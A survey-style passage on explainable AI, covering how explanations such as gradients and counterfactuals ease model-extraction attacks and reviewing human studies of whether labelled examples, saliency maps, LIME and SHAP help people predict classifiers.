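A company that sells a model's predictions may worry that a customer will use them to train a copy. Research on this threat also measures how much information an explanation contains, because a more informative explanation lets the customer copy the model with fewer queries. The copying is done by a program that can use every digit of every answer, so the results don't show how much a person would learn from the same explanation.

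The table compares explanations for someone trying to copy the classifier who knows only that its boundary is flat. Here, a counterfactual is the closest input on the other side of the boundary.

| What the explainer provides | What one of them reveals | How many fix a flat boundary over d features |
|---|---|---|
| A label | One yes-or-no answer | No finite number fixes it exactly |
| The model's score before the cut-off | One number | d + 1 |
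| A bracketing pair | Roughly one boundary point | About d, to within the width of the gaps |
| A counterfactual, by straight-line distance | A boundary point and the boundary's direction there | 1 |
| A counterfactual, by total change in the features | A boundary point | At most d + 1 |
| The score and its gradient | All the weights and the offset | 1 |

The two rows for counterfactuals come from Otto and colleagues. By straight-line distance, the counterfactual for (2,3) is (3,5). The step of one year and two thousand gives the weights, and the end point gives the cut-off. If the explainer instead minimises the total change, it changes only savings, and the counterfactual is (2,5.5). From this, the copier learns one boundary point, and that employment counts for no more than savings. Otto and colleagues also studied robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small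 changes don't undo them. With these, the copier also needs an ordinary label for each counterfactual, which doubles the number of queries.

#### Gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) compares gradients with scores. The gradient of the lender's score is (1,2) for every applicant, so a single gradient reveals both weights, although the copier still needs a score to find the cut-off.

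They also analysed a small neural network with one layer of h hidden units. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a flat wall in the input space and rises steadily on the other. The gradient changes only when the input crosses a wall, and the copier can work out the weights of that wall's unit from the size and direction of the change. The copier can find the walls by repeatedly halving a line through the space.

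Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the number of gradient queries needed grows in proportion to h·log h, regardless of the number of features. With scores alone, the number grows at least in proportion to d·h. The difference again comes from counting, since the network has about d·h weights and each gradient supplies d numbers. Labels alone would require more queries than scores, because each label gives only a yes or a no.

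The copies in the experiments were trained on the target model's answers. A copy of a small network for MNIST digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 score queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, copying the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 score queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. These figures measure accuracy against the correct labels, so they are weaker evidence about the boundary than they seem.

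Later work found a similar reduction in queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, describes MEGEX, an attack that generates its own images. It reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million. Results were less consistent for explanations derived from gradients. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients around an input, worked about as well as raw gradients, but in the MEGEX study it was less effective on CIFAR-10 than on simpler images.

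#### Counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can mislead a copier who treats them as ordinary labelled examples. A copier who places the boundary midway between (2,3) and its counterfactual, which lies just past (3,5), would put the cut-off near 10.5 instead of 13. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, call this error a decision boundary shift. They propose training the copy on the assumption that counterfactuals lie on the boundary or slightly to the approved side of it.

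The experiments used four tabular datasets with 400 queries and gave counterfactuals only for rejected cases. The copies agreed with the target model on 94% to 99% of test cases, compared with 89% to 92% when counterfactuals were treated as ordinary examples. Agreement also depended on the type of counterfactual. On one credit dataset with 200 queries, it was 96% for both the closest counterfactuals and the nearest real approved cases, but only 82% for a method that generates realistic counterfactuals.

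Dissanayake and Dutta proved that the line from a case to its closest counterfactual always meets a smooth boundary at right angles. Each counterfactual therefore gives a flat approximation of the boundary near that point, and someone copying the classifier can join these approximations together. If the approved region is convex, the proportion of inputs the copy gets wrong falls at a rate of n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d is the number of input dimensions.

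Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many counterfactuals with two features, and 1,024 times as many with 21. The rate at which the error shrinks doesn't determine how large it is at the start. If a boundary is nearly flat, a few pieces may already be enough, which could explain why 400 queries worked so well.

For neural networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, they derived a different bound. Suppose there are k pieces, and at least a proportion v of all inputs have their closest counterfactual on any given piece. The probability that n random queries find every piece is at least

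1 − k(1 − v)^n

If a boundary has 100 pieces and each query has at least a 0.001 chance of finding any given piece, about 7,600 queries give at least a 95% chance of finding them all. Most of the difficulty is in finding the small pieces, because few inputs lead to them.

It isn't clear whether gradients or counterfactuals reveal more about a neural network in practice. Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank the attacks because many studies vary the copying method, data and network type along with the explanation. Even query counts can be misleading, since a single explanation may require running the target model many times.

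The strongest results for counterfactuals concern decision trees, which classify inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed value. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to recover these trees exactly. The program requests the closest counterfactual to the centre of a region, splits the region where the label changes, and repeats this in each part. It stops splitting a part when there is no counterfactual in it, which proves that every input there has the same label. Ordinary labelled examples can't prove this for a tree, because a small pocket with the opposite label could always lie between them.

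The program may still need many queries. If a tree cuts each of two features at nine values, it can produce a chessboard of 100 squares, and the program must query every one. Five features cut the same way give 100,000 regions to check.

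## Do people predict a classifier better after seeing such examples?

A program can recover a boundary from a few well-chosen examples, but we need experiments to find out whether people do. These experiments usually ask people to predict the target model's output for a new input. In the Bayesian Teaching studies, people predicted better with helpful examples than with misleading ones, but it is much less clear that they predicted better than with no examples.

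### Predicting a classifier of photographs

In the largest of these studies, Yang and colleagues (2021) built their learner model from ResNet-50. They told people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two categories and guessed which category the robot would choose. They received no feedback on their guesses. The researchers excluded 25 people who had spent less than a second on each trial, leaving 631.

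The target model was wrong in 100 of the 150 trials. In those trials, the options were the correct category and the one the model had chosen. In the other 50, the model was right, and the options were the correct category and another that the model often confused with it.

The researchers varied three things:

- The categories had either their real names, such as "barn" and "flagpole", or the names "Category A" and "Category B".
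- Participants saw no examples, helpful examples or "random" examples, with two photographs from each category.
- They saw no saliency maps, maps drawn as coloured heat maps, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of each image.

These choices allow 18 combinations. The researchers left out the three with neither real names nor examples, because participants could only have guessed. Each of the remaining 15 conditions had between 33 and 76 participants.

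A set counted as helpful if it led the learner model to give the target model's label a probability above 0.8. The researchers chose the "random" sets so that the learner model's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rather than by ordinary random draws. As a result, about half of these sets pointed to the wrong answer.

### Belief projection

The control group saw the real category names but no examples or maps. They correctly predicted the target model's answer in 85% of the trials where it was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. Someone who recognised every photograph and assumed that the model did too would score 100% and 0%, while tossing a coin would give 50% on both.

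The control group's scores are closer to the first pattern, which is what belief projection would produce. Further evidence comes from seven raters, who said whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. Participants predicted the model's correct answers better, and its mistakes worse, when the categories were more familiar. For example, someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier is more willing to believe that the model has confused them.

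The researchers compared the control group with 66 people who saw the real names, helpful examples and saliency maps:

| Trials | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Target model right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Target model wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved predictions by reducing belief projection. However, the overall improvement depends on how often the target model was wrong in the experiment. The explanations raised people's prediction accuracy by 11.4 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when the model was right. If the same rates held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, people would predict its answers correctly in 80% of cases without the explanations and 75% with them. The explanations would improve overall accuracy only for a classifier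 that is wrong in more than about 36% of cases.

The explanations also did little to help people tell when the model was wrong, though they made people more inclined to expect mistakes. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general leaning towards one answer. A d′ of 0 means that someone can't tell the two kinds apart. The group averages give a d′ of 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them.

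### What the examples and the maps each contributed

The comparison above adds examples and maps at the same time, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each separately across all the conditions. Saliency maps made participants better at predicting the target model's errors and worse at predicting its correct answers. In one trial, the model labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, which could alert a viewer to the mistake.

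Overall, examples had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the classifier, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Helpful sets of examples did better than "random" ones only when the classifier was right, in which case they made the odds of a correct prediction about twice as high.

The researchers take this as evidence that examples need careful selection. That is reasonable, but the comparison exaggerates how much the helpful sets helped, because so many of the "random" ones were misleading. About half the participants who saw examples saw helpful ones, so we can roughly combine the two results. If people predict 85% of the model's correct answers without examples, they would predict about 88% with helpful examples and 78% with "random" ones, so most of the difference would come from the harm done by the "random" sets.

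The examples probably didn't help people predict the model's errors because their labels came from the original dataset, not from the model. A photograph labelled "barn" showed a barn, even if the target model would have called it something else. Such examples show what barns and flagpoles look like, but to predict that the model will call a barn a flagpole, a reader would need to see other barns that it has labelled that way. The study therefore tested sets with examples from two categories, but not strictly two-sided sets.

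Examples did help with unfamiliar categories when the model was right, perhaps because they taught participants what the categories were. In a separate study, people choosing between sets of examples slightly preferred helpful sets to random ones and strongly preferred them to misleading ones, especially for unfamiliar categories.

### Photographs that fool the classifier

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) directly compared helpful examples with no examples in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They divided 160 people equally between four conditions: no explanation, saliency maps, examples, or both. Every set of examples had passed the same cut-off of 0.8, but with a slightly different learner model.

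The target model was again ResNet-50. The 89 trials included ordinary photographs that it classified correctly, others that it got wrong, and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but a classifier gets confidently wrong. In one case, the model mistook an accordion for a breastplate.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers. Its coefficients give the following accuracy for a typical participant and category:

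| Photographs | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, target model right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary, target model wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Adversarial, target model wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Both kinds of explanation helped people predict the classifier's errors, and maps helped more. The researchers say that maps improved predictions on adversarial images about four times as much as examples did, but their coefficients give a smaller ratio, with a rise of 23 points for maps and 10 for examples. Predictions were slightly worse with maps and examples together than with maps alone.

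On ordinary photographs, examples raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by about 5 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 9 points when it was right. People would therefore predict an ordinary classifier better with these examples only if it was wrong more than about two-thirds of the time. With maps, the threshold is about one-seventh. People's ability to tell the model's correct answers from its errors, measured by d′, fell from 1.3 to 0.7 with examples and rose to 1.5 with maps.

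One possible reason is that people who saw no explanation already predicted 97% of the model's correct answers, which left almost no room for improvement. The wrong option in these trials was the category that the model most often confused with the right one, and seeing examples of it may have made it look more plausible. The learner model doesn't include a prior expectation that the target model is right, so it would not have predicted this harm.

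### Radiologists predicting an x-ray classifier

The pneumothorax study by Folke and colleagues comes closer to testing two-sided sets, because its examples had the target model's labels. The participants were seven radiology residents and a medical student.

The study began with eight prediction trials, two each for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. In each trial, participants first diagnosed an x-ray themselves. They then saw four examples, one of each type, each with a saliency map and the target model's estimated probability of a pneumothorax. Finally, they saw the saliency map for the x-ray in question and predicted the target model's diagnosis. After each trial, they learned whether they had been right.

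On average, the participants correctly predicted six of the target model's eight diagnoses, and all scored between five and seven. The model was wrong in half the trials, so a radiologist who diagnosed every x-ray correctly and assumed that the model agreed would score four. A less accurate radiologist who made the same assumption would also average four, unless they tended to misdiagnose the same x-rays as the model. Eight people who were only guessing would be very unlikely to average six, so the participants must have learned something about the model.

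But participants may not have learned from the examples. The saliency map showed the pixel probabilities that decide the target model's diagnosis, from black for 0 to white for 1. A participant could do well by looking for a large bright patch, without using the examples. Participants could also have learned how large and bright the patch had to be from the feedback after each trial.

They could have learned this information, which determines the boundary, from the examples too. The prediction trials had no second group that saw the same maps and feedback without the examples, so we can't tell whether they did.

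#### Deciding when to certify the model

The second part of the study did compare examples with no examples. Participants saw 16 more x-rays with the target model's diagnoses and decided whether to certify the model for similar images. They saw examples and saliency maps for eight of the x-rays, and only the x-ray's own saliency map for the other eight. The researchers matched each x-ray in one block of eight with a similar one in the other.

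Participants certified the model in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). The examples made no reliable difference, but the test was weak because each block had only 64 decisions. Every participant had also seen eight sets of examples in the prediction trials, so the block without examples didn't show how people decide when they have never seen any.

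Participants mostly certified the model when they agreed with its diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis. Folke and colleagues describe the gap between 72% and 39% as appropriate trust, but radiologists who certify when they agree, and who are right more often than not, would produce such a gap without seeing any explanation.

In a few more encouraging comments, participants explained that they refused to certify the model after a correct diagnosis because it had done badly on a certain kind of case, such as lungs that had been operated on. They were judging how the model handled a group of x-rays, which a reader can only learn by seeing several cases.

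### Teaching examples and typical examples

The method had some earlier successes. In *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018) taught people the categories that a machine-learning model had learned from labelled images, then measured how well people could predict the model. Yang and Shafto reported on their 2017 poster that the best examples for such a model taught people its predictions better than random ones did. The best examples varied in ways unrelated to the category but were not highly atypical.

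The poster also describes a 2016 experiment by Schweinhart and colleagues. A model had sorted photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes by the direction of the lines in them. In the first part, 357 people saw either pairs of photographs chosen by Bayesian Teaching or pairs close to the average of each category. They then sorted ambiguous photographs roughly midway between the averages.

The teaching pairs worked better, which suggests that typical examples are not the best way to show people where one category ends and another begins. But the model had found these categories without any labels, so this was not a test of explaining a classifier. Both groups saw examples, so the result doesn't show how much better people did than they would have with no examples.

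### Newer prediction tasks

More recent studies separate learning from testing. In *ConSim* (2025), a person or a language model reads a description of the task, sees some inputs with the target model's predictions, and then predicts its output for new inputs. *VisionLogic* (2025) included a control group without explanations and let participants look back at the training examples during the test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted how a simulated AI would label graphs of measurements over time, with heat maps as explanations. They saw the AI's label after each practice trial, but not during the test. The x-ray study would have been easier to interpret if it had also withheld feedback during its test.

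In these designs, labelled examples are part of the training, and the researchers measure what another explanation adds to them. Testing the examples themselves would require groups that see different examples. For the lending model, one group could see only approvals, another a random mix of approvals and rejections, and a third several bracketing pairs. All three would predict the model's decisions for the same new applicants, some close to the cut-off and some far from it. A fourth group would make the same predictions without seeing any examples, to show how well people can guess from general knowledge about lending.

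The test must also require people to predict the model's label. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, 98 people saw an image, the model's prediction and three neighbouring examples, and judged whether the prediction was correct. This measures how well people spot errors when they already know the model's prediction. Someone could do well by recognising the image, without being able to predict the model's label for another one.

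### Learning the wrong lesson about the world

People can also learn something true about a classifier from an example but draw a false conclusion about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with an imaginary AI system that predicts salaries. The system used nine factors, including education, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. They asked people to advise a friend who wanted to earn more.

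The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. A control group heard nothing about an AI system. A second group learned that the system predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. All three groups rated how well each factor predicts a high salary, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it.

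The group that saw counterfactuals recommended acting on the factors more strongly than the other groups did, but didn't rate the factors as more predictive of salary than the second group did. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary, not just what correlates with one. There was no detectable effect for education or for working in the public or private sector, probably because most people already thought these affect pay.

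The effect was small, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 271 people and also tested a corrective note. Half of them read that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor associated with higher pay may not cause it. In the group with counterfactuals, the note also explained that the explanations were about correlations too. The counterfactuals had the same effect as before on people who didn't see the note, but among those who did, the recommendations fell to about the level of the group that had seen only the prediction.

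The warning takes little effort to add and seems worth printing beside any pair of examples that differ in one feature. But the participants in these experiments read sentences about one person, and the results don't show that two labelled cases side by side would mislead them as much. The risk also depends on what the classifier's output is used for. The lending model rejects (2,5) and approves (2,6), so an applicant at (2,5) who saves another thousand will get the loan, but the pair doesn't show that saving more makes anyone more likely to repay it. With the salary system there is no decision to change, so Tom would gain nothing by buying the plant.

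### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as readers instead. In *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025), one language model reads about 150 inputs with the labels that two classifiers give them, and describes where the classifiers' decision boundaries differ. A second language model gets this description, some new inputs and one classifier's labels for them, and predicts the other classifier's labels.

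The researchers tested pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points, on data about blood donation, diabetes and cars. They report an overall accuracy of up to 80% for pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs. The second language model would have scored 75% to 80% on these pairs if it had ignored the description and copied the labels it was given. The researchers compare their results with random guessing, which is therefore too easy a standard.

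The separate scores for agreements and disagreements are more informative. For one type of classifier on the blood donation data, a second language model given descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted correctly for 64% of the inputs where the two classifiers disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed. Copying one classifier's labels to predict the other's would score 0% on disagreements and 100% on agreements. With two possible labels, copying most of the classifier's labels and switching the rest at random would always give scores that add up to about 100%. The model's scores add up to 147%, so it must have had some idea of where the classifiers differed.

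It may not have got this idea from the description, because it could see the feature names and might have used its own knowledge of blood donation. The main experiments can't rule this out, since they have no condition without a description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to rely on. A good score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

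The first language model did best when it saw the rules inside the decision trees as well as the examples. Its overall accuracy rose to about 90%, clearly better than copying. The corresponding gains for the other two types of classifier were small. All the language models date from 2024, and newer ones may describe a boundary better from examples alone. Even so, a language model that reads 150 labelled inputs at once has a very different task from a radiologist who looks at four x-rays.

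### Software professionals reading boundary pairs

Software testers have long used pairs of similar inputs on either side of a change in a program's behaviour. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate short explanations of 20 such pairs, five for each of four small programs. The participants didn't know when they rated the explanations that the language model GPT-4.1 had written them. One program checked email addresses, and a typical pair was a valid address with a single dot in the first part and an invalid one with two dots in a row.

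Participants rated the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. Overall, 63.5% of the ratings were positive and 17% were negative. But participants never had to predict a program's output, and no group saw the pairs without the text, so the study can't show whether the pairs or the text improved anyone's understanding.

It does show that printing the examples next to an explanation in words can help readers catch mistakes in the explanation. One pair contained dates in the years 199 and 200, which the program printed as "0199" and "0200". GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the year had gone from three digits to four. Participants could see both outputs, and some pointed out the mistake. The pair got noticeably low ratings for usefulness and correctness.

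Some participants found it hard to learn from unrealistic inputs, such as a person 20 cm tall, and complained that some pairs didn't cross a boundary because both outputs were of the same kind. The six people interviewed asked for more examples close to each boundary. Akbarova and colleagues recommend showing at least one further pair on either side of the original, so that readers can see how the behaviour changes with the input. For the lending model, adding (6,3) and (6,4) to (4,4) and (4,5) would show that applicants with more years of employment need less in savings.

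## How do labelled examples compare with feature attributions?

Feature attributions score the features of a single input, whereas labelled examples leave readers to work out which features matter. How well one can replace the other depends partly on how the explainer calculates the scores. Three common methods are gradients, LIME and SHAP.

### Gradients

The gradient of a model's score lists how quickly the score rises as each feature increases. The lending model approves anyone whose score, x1 + 2·x2, exceeds 13, and the gradient of that score is (1,2) everywhere. One more year in the job adds 1 to the score, and another thousand in savings adds 2.

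A gradient is at right angles to the surface of equal score that passes through the input. For example, applicants at (4,7) and (2,8) both score 18, because the second has two years fewer and one thousand more, which changes the score by −2 + 2 = 0. The decision boundary is also a surface of equal score, so the gradient at a point on the boundary shows which way the boundary faces there.

When a case is away from the boundary, the gradient there may point in a different direction from the gradient at the boundary. Suppose another lender multiplies years by savings in thousands and approves anyone whose result exceeds 16. At (2,4), the gradient is (4,2), so a year seems to be worth two thousand in savings. An applicant who moves in the direction of that gradient reaches the boundary near (3.4,4.7), where a year is worth only about 1.4 thousand.

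Many classifiers output probabilities, and Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that the gradient of a probability can be too small to be informative when the input is far from the boundary. Suppose the lending model turned its score into a probability of approval with the logistic function, which gives 50% at the cut-off. The gradient would be about (0.20,0.39) at (4,5), which scores 14, but only (0.007,0.013) at (4,7). Both gradients give the features the same relative weight, but a reader who saw only the second might conclude that neither feature matters.

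### LIME

LIME needs only the target model's outputs. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, describe how the standard version explains a prediction from tabular data:

1. It divides each numerical feature into ranges and notes which range the case falls into.
2. It creates new cases by picking ranges at random and drawing a value from each.
3. It gets the target model's probability of one chosen label for every new case.
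4. For each feature, it records whether the new case falls in the same range as the original. Cases that resemble the original more closely get more weight.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the probabilities from these records. The coefficients are the scores.

For a photograph, LIME hides patches of the image instead of changing ranges, and for a text it removes words.

LIME's scores therefore summarise a set of labelled examples. Suppose the applicant at (4,7) falls in the ranges "three to six years" and "at least five thousand", and LIME creates only three other cases:

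| Applicant | Three to six years? | At least five thousand? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,7) | Yes | Yes | Approved |
| (1,7) | No | Yes | Approved |
| (4,3) | Yes | No | Rejected |
| (1,3) | No | No | Rejected |

If approval counts as 1, rejection as 0 and every case has equal weight, the savings range gets a score of 1 and the employment range gets 0. Replacing (1,3) with (8,3), an applicant who scores 14 and is therefore approved, changes the savings range's score to 0.5 and the employment range's score to −0.5.

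The negative score arises because "outside the range" covers both one year and eight years, so it doesn't show that four years in the job counts against the applicant. A reader can work this out from the four labelled applicants, but not from the two scores alone. However, LIME typically uses thousands of cases, so a reader needs some kind of summary.

In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto describe the decision boundary near the case as what LIME's explanation should lead a learner to infer. A two-sided set of labelled examples can have the same target. They model LIME's learner as a linear model that reconstructs the boundary from the feature weights. People rarely get enough information to do the same. The original LIME work displayed only the features with positive weights, such as the parts of a photograph that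 supported the label, and these don't determine a boundary.

### When LIME's sample misses the boundary

If all of LIME's variations fall on the approved side and the surrogate model learns from labels, the best fit is a constant and every score is zero. Sokol and colleagues therefore say that a sampler that works directly with the original features must produce cases from more than one class, or at least cases with clearly different probabilities.

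Suppose an explainer makes 150 variations of the applicant at (4,7) by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. The lending model would reject about two of them on average, and has a 15% chance of rejecting none. For an applicant at (5,8), that chance rises to 97%.

Using the model's probabilities helps because they can vary even among approved applicants. But the attribution scores then describe how the model's confidence changes within the approved region, and features may matter differently at the boundary if it is curved. ABLE avoids this problem by training its surrogate model on pairs of examples from opposite sides of the boundary.

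Sokol and colleagues used a classifier of iris flowers to demonstrate the problem. They generated 150 points around one flower with several sampling methods. Some methods had trouble reaching even the nearest boundary, and the samples contained very uneven numbers of each class. The researchers expect cases far from any boundary to be common when there are many features.

Even with examples from both sides of the boundary, a surrogate model can summarise it poorly. On an artificial dataset with a complicated boundary, a linear surrogate put part of one class on the wrong side. A decision tree followed the boundary more closely and produced rules a person could read.

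LIME can also miss important features. Ross and colleagues combined iris measurements with breast cancer records, giving each case 34 features, four of them from the irises. Their network classified about 92% of cases correctly, but only 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test cases. The network therefore relied on those measurements, but the only important feature LIME found came from the cancer data. Gradients gave a better explanation. The researchers suggest that LIME works best when it can hide a few meaningful parts of an input, which is hard to do with continuous measurements.

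### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the players in a game. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) explains that a feature's Shapley value depends on how the model's output differs between sets of features that include it and sets that don't. An explainer can leave a feature out by replacing its value with a typical one.

Suppose the average applicant is at (3,4) and scores 11. Changing years of employment from 3 to 4 raises the score by 1, and changing savings from 4 to 7 raises it by 6. The order of the changes makes no difference here, so the SHAP values for the applicant at (4,7) are 1 for employment and 6 for savings. They add up to 7, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

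When the order of the changes matters, SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose the output is the label, with 1 for approval, and the cut-off is 17 instead of 13. The lender rejects (4,4) and (3,7), so neither change is enough by itself. Whichever change comes second gets all the credit, and the average gives each feature 0.5. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so explainers usually approximate the values.

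### What each kind of explanation leaves out

A stricter lender might use the same formula as the lending model but a cut-off of 20. Both models have a gradient of (1,2), and both give SHAP values of 1 and 6 for the score at (4,7). But the first lender approves this applicant and the second rejects them, so a single labelled example, (4,7) with "approved", is enough to tell which lender's model is being explained.

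This gap exists because the attributions explain the score. If SHAP explained the label instead, employment would get a value of 0 and savings a value of 1 for the original lender, and both would get 0 for the stricter lender. Printing the applicant's score and the cut-off next to the attribution would also close the gap.

Labelled examples can fail to distinguish two rules that attributions tell apart. The lending model rejects (2,3) and approves (4,7), but so does a rule that approves anyone with more than three years in their job. Their gradients differ, because the lending model's is (1,2) and the job rule's is (1,0). A third example, (1,7), would also distinguish them, since the lending model approves this applicant with a score of 15 and the job rule rejects them. But to choose that example, the explainer has to know which mistaken rule the reader has in mind, and with many features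 there are many such rules.

### Predicting a model with each kind of explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of classifiers that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave over 2,100 answers.

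In one type of test, participants saw 16 inputs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 inputs with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new inputs were balanced between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the true label. In the other type, participants saw an input with its prediction and then predicted the output for an edited version, with and without an explanation of the original.

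One method in the study, Decision Boundary, searches around an input for cases with the opposite label and picks the one that differs in the fewest features. It then shows the changes one at a time, with the model's margin for or against the label after each step. For example, the path from the rejected applicant at (2,3) to an accepted one at (4,5) goes through (4,3). The margins are −5, −3 and 1, so two more years added 2 to the margin and two thousand more in savings added 4. This gives the reader both labelled examples from each side of the boundary and a rough feature attribution.

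The other methods were LIME, Anchor (which finds rules that keep the prediction the same), a prototype method (which shows the most similar typical case with feature scores) and a composite of all four. The table shows how each changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Income records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
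| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's improvement on income records was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the answers by type of test instead, the only significant result was a 9.5-point gain for prototypes in predicting the classifier's labels for edited inputs. Decision Boundary gained 2.5 points on that test, which could easily be chance, even though the test directly measures how well people predict the effect of changes on the label.

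This is weak evidence that attributions are better than boundary examples. The gap between LIME and Decision Boundary on income records is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 13. There were 20 comparisons across both ways of grouping the answers, so about one would probably look significant by chance. The prototype method is also itself a classifier, so the people who used it were predicting a different model's output.

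Participants in the first type of test had already seen 16 labelled inputs, so the study measured what LIME added to ordinary examples, not whether it could replace them. LIME's explanations also included the intercept and the predicted output, which provide the information about the cut-off that attributions alone leave out. Attributions may have helped more with income records because the same few features appear in every record, while a word that matters in one review may not appear in the next.

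#### Analogous pairs and scored words

In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) compared example-based explanations, which they called analogies, with feature attributions for a model that measures how similar two sentences are. Each analogy was another pair of sentences related in a similar way. For instance, if one sentence in the original pair added background information that the other left out, the analogy might be a pair on an unrelated subject with the same difference.

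The 41 participants, mostly from data science, engineering and business analytics, used the explanations to predict whether the model would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Each person answered 30 questions about ten sentence pairs. Participants predicted about equally well with the researchers' analogies and with the researchers' attributions, which account for interactions between words. They did significantly better with either of these than with two other ways of choosing examples or a simpler attribution that ignores interactions.

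How the explainer chose examples or calculated scores mattered more than whether it used labelled examples or feature attributions. The ranking also depended on sentence length, since the simpler attribution was the best of the three alternatives for long sentences and the worst for short ones.

Both of the better methods may have made the task too easy. The attributions came with an estimate of the model's output, and the analogies were selected to have outputs close to the answer and were shown with those outputs. Participants could have done well by copying the estimate or the displayed outputs, though the researchers report further evidence that participants used their own judgement with the analogies. The results may also not apply to two-sided sets, because the model wasn't a classifier and the analogous pairs didn't bracket a boundary.

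### Finding the features that matter from examples

Attributions are designed to show which features matter, but people can sometimes work this out from examples. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with computer-drawn animals made of blocks. A network learned to tell two species apart, mainly by the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape informative about the species. Changing the legs alone flipped 42% of the network's predictions, compared with 7% for colour and 4% for shape.

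One group saw the simplest explanation, a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" of one species to "very certain" of the other, with "unsure" in the middle. The grid is a large set of examples from both sides of the boundary, including some near it. Another group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's label flipped. The last group saw "concepts", sets of example images with highlighted regions that the network treated as similar.

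All three groups judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Of the 240 participants, the researchers kept 192 and excluded the rest for careless answers or serious misunderstandings. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements:

| | Labelled grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
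| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals made it easier to notice the legs and the colour, probably because people saw the same animal change. But they also changed the background slightly, and some participants thought this change mattered. With any generated pair, the reader may learn from a difference that the generator introduced by accident.

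People who looked at the grid often expected a relevant feature to match the label every time. When they found blue animals of both species, many concluded that colour was irrelevant, although it influenced the network. Labelled examples seem to show strong patterns better than weak ones.

The study didn't test feature attributions, but it showed concepts by highlighting regions of an image, and participants had trouble because colour and shape occupy the same regions. Someone who sees the whole animal highlighted can't tell whether its colour or its shape made the difference. A saliency map has the same limitation, since it shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to but not which properties of those parts.

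### Preferred explanations are not always more informative

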